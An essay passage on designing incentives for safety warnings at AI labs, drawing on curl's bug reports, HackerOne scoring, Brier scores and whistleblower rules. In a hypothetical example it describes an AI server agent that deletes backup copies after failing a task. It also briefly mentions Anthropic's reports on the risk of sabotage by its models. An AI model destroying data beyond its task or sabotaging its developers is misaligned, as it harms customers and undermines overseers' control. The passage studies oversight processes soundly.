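In November Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more a year earlier.

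Human reporters exaggerate too. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is almost unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem, even though curl no longer pays more for serious ones. Finding a serious flaw is presumably still good for a researcher's reputation.

From 26 October, curl asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers could help check and repair them. It still handles serious flaws privately, because attackers can read public reports too. Ending the bounty or banning careless reporters would not have helped much with this flood of reports, because most were accurate and the team had too few people.

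### Points for valid reports

HackerOne, whose website curl uses, keeps a score for everyone who reports flaws there. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, each person starts with 100 points. They gain seven when the developers accept a report, lose five if it describes no real problem, and lose ten if it is spam. People with low scores can file only a limited number of reports in a given period.

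This penalises careless reports, and AI does not remove the penalty. If a wrong report loses five points, someone who wants to keep their score from falling should file only if the chance of being right is above 5/12, or about 42%.

HackerOne also makes some allowance for honest mistakes. If a report contains valid information but needs no action, developers can close it as "informative" without deducting points. Reporters can also withdraw a report without penalty before the developers accept it. So a researcher who discovers her own mistake is better off admitting it than continuing to argue, which is a good incentive for anyone who gives warnings.

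HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* describes a second score, Signal, which is a person's average points per report, excluding informative and withdrawn reports. It ranges from −10 to 7. Node.js, another widely used software project, responded to a rush of poor reports by requiring a Signal of at least 1. If a person's counted reports are all either valid or worth −5, at least half of them must be valid to meet this requirement.

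HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, so the rule disadvantages newcomers. They had some access at first, but since 19 February 2026 anyone without a Signal has had to contact the Node.js security team through a chat service (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*). A newcomer can still report an important discovery, but it takes more effort.

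### Paying for candour, a case or a flaw

The table compares what people must do to benefit under each system, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

| | What earns the benefit | Benefit | Honest report that proves mistaken | Sanction for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | Reporting promptly and openly | Confidentiality; relief from fines and suspensions | Same benefit | None for a poor report; no relief for deliberate violations |
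| SEC tips | A successful case with penalties above $1 million | 10–30% of the money collected | Protection from retaliation, but no award | Permanent bar after three frivolous award claims |
| Bug bounties on HackerOne | A flaw that the developers confirm | Money and points | No money, and sometimes a loss of five points | Loss of ten points for spam; limits on filing; bans |

A bounty has an advantage over the other ways of judging warnings by results because the developers only have to confirm the flaw, not wait for an attack. The researcher gets paid even if the developers repair the flaw and no attacker ever finds it. This solves the problem of averted events for any danger that people can demonstrate in advance.

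A bounty does not help with a danger that may not be there. The engineer's flaw had only a 5% chance of being real. It was well worth checking for, but 19 times out of 20 a bounty would pay her nothing. If she gave many such warnings through HackerOne, was right about 5% of them and lost five points for each of the others, her Signal would be about −4.4. Node.js would refuse her reports, even though each had been worth checking.

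A lab could try to make up for this with a larger prize. If R is what she receives when her warning is confirmed, measured in the same units as her penalties, her threshold for warning becomes

p > f/(f + vm + R).

With f and vm both equal to 1, the threshold is 50% without a prize. Lowering it to the lab's 1% would require a prize worth 98 times the penalty for a false alarm. If she gave one such warning a year, she might also wait more than a decade to win the prize.

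NASA's system avoids this because it gives a pilot the same protection whether or not the hazard she describes is real. It can be this generous because a needless report takes up little more than the time analysts spend reading it, and nobody has to ground an aircraft. A warning that delays the release of an AI model causes much more disruption, so a lab that offered the same protection would need some other way to discourage careless warnings.

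## How an AI lab could judge and reward warnings

A lab can discourage careless warnings without punishing false alarms if it judges the work behind each warning before anyone knows whether the danger was real. No AI company appears to have published a complete procedure for this, but some of the steps are already in use, and experimental evidence supports a few of them.

### One warning from start to finish

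Suppose the engineer is testing an AI agent that will manage companies' servers. In two of 400 test runs, the agent failed at a task and then deleted the backup copies. The lab plans to release the agent in three weeks. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the released agent will delete backups on a large scale within six months and cause $1 billion of damage. A $10 million repair would prevent this.

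She puts the claim on a dated form, with her probability, the six-month limit and the logs of the two runs. She also asks the lab to repeat the test before the release, and lists the evidence against her claim, including the 398 runs in which nothing went wrong. Her claim should pass what Tetlock and Mellers call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could tell whether it comes true without asking what she meant. "The agent may be unsafe" fails this test, but "customers will lose at least $1 billion within six months because the agent deleted their backups" passes. The case for writing down a number is fairly strong, since doing so reduced the blame for a false alarm in Caviola and colleagues' experiments.

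A specialist from outside the product team then makes a quick check with a budget of $100,000, in this case by running the version due for release another 2,000 times. Suppose the deletions have a 90% chance of reappearing if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. If they don't reappear, the probability of the danger falls from 5% to about 0.6%, below the 1% at which the repair is worth its cost. If the deletions do reappear, the probability rises to 32%. The developers of curl check security reports in much the same way, though a flaw in a program is easier to confirm than a tendency in an AI model.

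One named executive would have to answer in writing at least a week before the release. The executive could order the repair, ask for more tests or go ahead, but would have to give reasons and their own probability. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal at an AI lab. The argument for it comes from cases like the CIA cables about the September 11 hijackers, which dozens of people read although none had a clear duty to act. The monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires would be too slow here, because the first might arrive after the release.

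The executive can also order a temporary safeguard, such as making the agent ask a person before it deletes anything. Labs already take some precautions before they have confirmed a danger. In February Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research at which its policy required a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It published a report anyway, because it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold. In May 2025 it had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. This approach helps people who warn, since they need only show that nobody can rule the danger out. But almost no danger can be ruled out completely, so the approach best suits precautions that take little time or money.

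If the executive refuses or misses the deadline, the warning goes automatically to someone who gains nothing from the release, and then to the board. Similarly, under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can report a suspected breach to the officer responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board hears about these reports every quarter, whether or not Anthropic found them justified. SB 53 also requires quarterly updates, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that a company need not send them to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

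But AIWI, a group that studies whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that this channel still covers only breaches of the policy. It might therefore not accept the engineer's warning. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The forum would be a reasonable place for her warning if somebody had a duty to answer it.

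Finally, two reviewers grade her reasoning before they know the result of the check or what happened after the release. They see the form and the logs but not her name. They ask whether the evidence supported 5% and whether she left anything out, and they grade the executive's answer the same way. The experiments on outcome bias support this step, because reviewers who don't know the outcome can't be influenced by it. Whether it would make staff more willing to warn is unknown.

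Anthropic has tried a version of this review on its own claims. For a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it asked an internal stress-testing team and METR to criticise its reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). They were judging a company's argument that a model was safe enough, but judging an employee's warning that a model is unsafe takes much the same skills.

### Scoring 20 warnings

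Reviewers can have favourites, and staff can learn to write forms that merely look rigorous, so a lab will want to measure results as well. The usual measure is the Brier score (lower is better), which Friedman used for the security officials.

Suppose the engineer gives 20 warnings, each with a stated probability of 5%, and one comes true. A silent colleague in effect says 0% every time, and an alarmist says 80%. The last two columns of the table show what the lab gains or loses, compared with never acting, if it acts whenever the stated probability makes acting worthwhile. Acting on the real danger averts a loss of $1 billion.

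| Stated each time | Brier score | Result if acting costs $10 million | Result if acting costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | Gains $800 million | No action |
| 0% | 0.05 | No action | No action |
| 80% | 0.61 | Gains $800 million | Loses $1 billion |

When acting on a warning costs $10 million, the lab spends $200 million on the engineer's 20 warnings and saves $1 billion. Following her silent colleague's advice would have cost it that $1 billion, yet his Brier score is almost as good as hers. The alarmist's score is far worse, but his advice is as valuable as hers at this price, because the lab should act on a 5% risk anyway. His advice does harm when acting costs $100 million, because the lab should then ignore 5% risks but would believe his 80% estimates and spend $2 billion to save $1 billion.

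Under the Brier score, someone who states a probability of q when the true chance is p can expect a score (q − p)² worse than if they had stated p. Nobody can expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe, which is why statisticians call the measure "proper". But if the true chance is 5%, stating 0% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, while stating 80% worsens it by 0.5625. The score also penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, remark that an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect much public praise.

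The lab could try to correct this by giving more weight to errors about dangers that prove real, but the simplest way of doing so rewards engineers for overstating the risk. If the lab multiplies the squared error by 100 whenever the danger is real, an engineer who believes the probability of danger is 5% gets her best expected score by stating 84%.

Judging people only after disasters also encourages them to exaggerate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecaster with one whose forecasts were deliberately far too high. The exaggerator's average error was about four times as large. But when they counted only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, nobody examines an exaggerated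 forecast if no disaster happens, but the forecaster gets credit if one does.

Lerch and colleagues give a real example of judgement after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a two-year sentence for the official. The trial would give other scientists good reason to warn about every tremor.

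Keeping two separate records is safer. One uses the Brier score to cover every forecast and shows whether people tend to exaggerate. The other shows, in dollars, what the lab gained or lost by acting on their warnings.

### Why track records take so long

Ten warnings at 5% were too few to judge the engineer by, and 20 are not much better. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 comes true, and her silent colleague would then have a perfect score while she would not. She would have to give 59 warnings before the chance that none came true fell below 5%, which would take almost 20 years at three serious warnings a year.

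The lab should therefore also score claims that it can check sooner. Based on the figures above, the engineer should give about a 14% chance that the deletions will reappear in the 2,000 extra runs, and she will know within days whether they did. Suppose she makes 40 such predictions over two years, each at 30%. About 12 should come true. If four or fewer do, she is probably overestimating, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 400 times.

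Predictions like these also help when she and the executive disagree. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that opponents agree in advance on a test and on how far each possible result should change their minds. The engineer might agree to lower her estimate below 1% after 2,000 clean runs, and the executive might agree to raise his above 1% after a single deletion. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a structured exchange on a much larger question, recruiting 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it to find out what drove their disagreement.

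Skill at short-term predictions does not settle who is right about a catastrophe, however. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term dangers to humanity and about nearer events. They included specialists and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other questions. The two groups disagreed widely about the long-term dangers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Overall accuracy therefore gave little reason to trust one group over the other about the long term. Respondents underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

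The lab should judge warnings by results when those arrive quickly. In a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in August 2014, the organisers randomly assigned people to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Other forecasters rated the reasoning without knowing who had written it. The combined forecasts of people judged on accuracy had an error score about 15% lower than those of people judged on reasoning. This is evidence against judging everything by its reasoning. But participants could learn from their mistakes as questions closed, and nobody gets that practice with catastrophes, so the lab has little choice but to judge warnings about them by their reasoning.

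### Asking everyone

The procedure described so far depends on somebody deciding to speak up. The lab could instead ask all staff every month how likely the next release is to cause serious harm, and what dangers they see, however remote. Caviola has suggested routine questions of this kind, since an expert who answers one is only doing what her employer asked. Managers would also hear from the many engineers who put a risk at 5%, not just the one who puts it at 60%. The idea is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it produces better warnings.

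A badly designed survey can hide how likely staff think a danger is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. One heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer.

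Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant. Four then settled on the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR agreed that the risk was very low but needed other evidence to reach that conclusion.

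METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample and either a "<1%" option or letting people enter any percentage. A lab should also question a random sample of the people who gave low answers. If it questions only those who are worried, the follow-up can lower the estimate but not raise it.

People would probably answer more frankly if they were anonymous, since participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies were more willing to warn when their names stayed secret. But managers can't ask an anonymous person what she saw, credit her or keep a record of her accuracy. In a team of five, they may guess who she is anyway. As a compromise, an outside organisation could hold the names and give each person a permanent code. It could then pass questions and answers between the lab and each person, and the lab could score her predictions under her code.

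Anonymity can also fail. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who used the internal channel in good faith but without reasonable cause would have no claim under the law's ban on retaliation if her employer identified her and punished her. A lab could close this gap itself by promising to protect everyone who reports in good faith.

### How people could game the procedure

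Staff whose careers depend on a Brier score will be tempted to make easy predictions, such as that there won't be a server fire tomorrow. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which varies much less than in St. Louis. They also question whether the well-calibrated Canadian intelligence analysts, who had near-perfect scores on more than half of their forecasts, were answering easy questions. A lab can reduce the problem by having somebody else choose the questions and comparing people only with colleagues who answered the same ones.

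Inflating a small probability barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score. An engineer who believes a danger is 5% likely but reports 20% makes her expected score only 0.0225 worse, and she may accept that to get her managers' attention. She has less reason to exaggerate if the lab promises to quickly check any well-supported warning with a probability above, say, 0.1%. The reviewers should also ask how she arrived at her figure.

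Floods of warnings are a bigger threat now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds, as curl's developers discovered. A hundred checks at $100,000 each would cost as much as repairing the flaw. The lab could merge duplicates and allow each person three full checks at a time, so that someone with ten worries would have to rank them. Somebody should still read the warnings that don't get a full check, because a usually careless colleague may occasionally find something important.

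A manager who wants to punish the engineer for her warning will rarely say so. He may criticise her communication skills or stop giving her important work. For two years after a warning, someone outside her chain of management should compare her pay, ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues. That person should also have to approve any dismissal during that time. The comparison can't show whether one person was punished, since people have bad years for many reasons, but it could reveal a pattern across many people. If a fifth of all staff get a poor rating, we would expect about six of every 30 people who warned to get one. Twelve or more poor ratings in a group of 30 would occur by chance only about once in 100 times.

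Managers could also influence the review by choosing friendly reviewers or deciding what they see. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this in reviews of the company's own risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of the company's directors, must approve the external reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company must also send staff criticism of a report to the board and the trust. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review. It did not, and METR wants companies' control over future reviews limited to removing sensitive information.

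An employee who gives a warning could choose one of its two reviewers and the board the other, and both reviewers could ask for any log. An auditor should also reopen a random sample of warnings that managers rejected. Otherwise, a manager who wrongly rejected a warning would face questions only if disaster followed.

### What to reward and what to punish

A lab could give an annual award for the best-reasoned warnings, based on grades given before anyone knew the outcomes. Unlike the Israeli army's award to V., this award would not depend on a disaster happening. People who investigated a danger carefully and decided not to warn should also be eligible, or staff will have a reason to find something alarming in every test.

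The engineer should also get credit for withdrawing a warning when the evidence turns against it. The forecasting tournament did this by averaging each person's score over all the days a question was open. Suppose someone forecasts 80%, changes it to 5% after ten of 100 days, and the event never happens. His average score is about 0.07, compared with 0.64 if he had stuck to 80%, and lower is better. The credit for withdrawing a warning should be smaller than the credit for a sound one, or people could gain by filing weak warnings and withdrawing them. She should also have to tell the reviewers what changed her mind, so that a manager can't quietly pressure her into dropping a real concern.

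The lab should still punish people who fabricate evidence, for instance by inventing the two failed runs, or conceal it, for instance by leaving out a test that found nothing wrong. An honest misreading of a log is neither, and before punishing her the lab should have to show that she knew what she was doing. The same rules should apply to a manager who hides a bad test result to get a release approved.

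Deciding when persistence becomes misconduct is harder. V. was right to keep warning after a superior called her scenario imaginary. The lab should judge whether the person responds to the correction. If a check shows that the two failed runs came from an older version of the agent, the engineer can still argue that the new version may have the same flaw, as long as she explains why. If she sends the same warning a third time without mentioning the check, she is ignoring evidence. The lab could then suspend her right to full checks for a few months, and consider dismissing her only if she carried on. The manager whose release she delayed should have no part in that decision.
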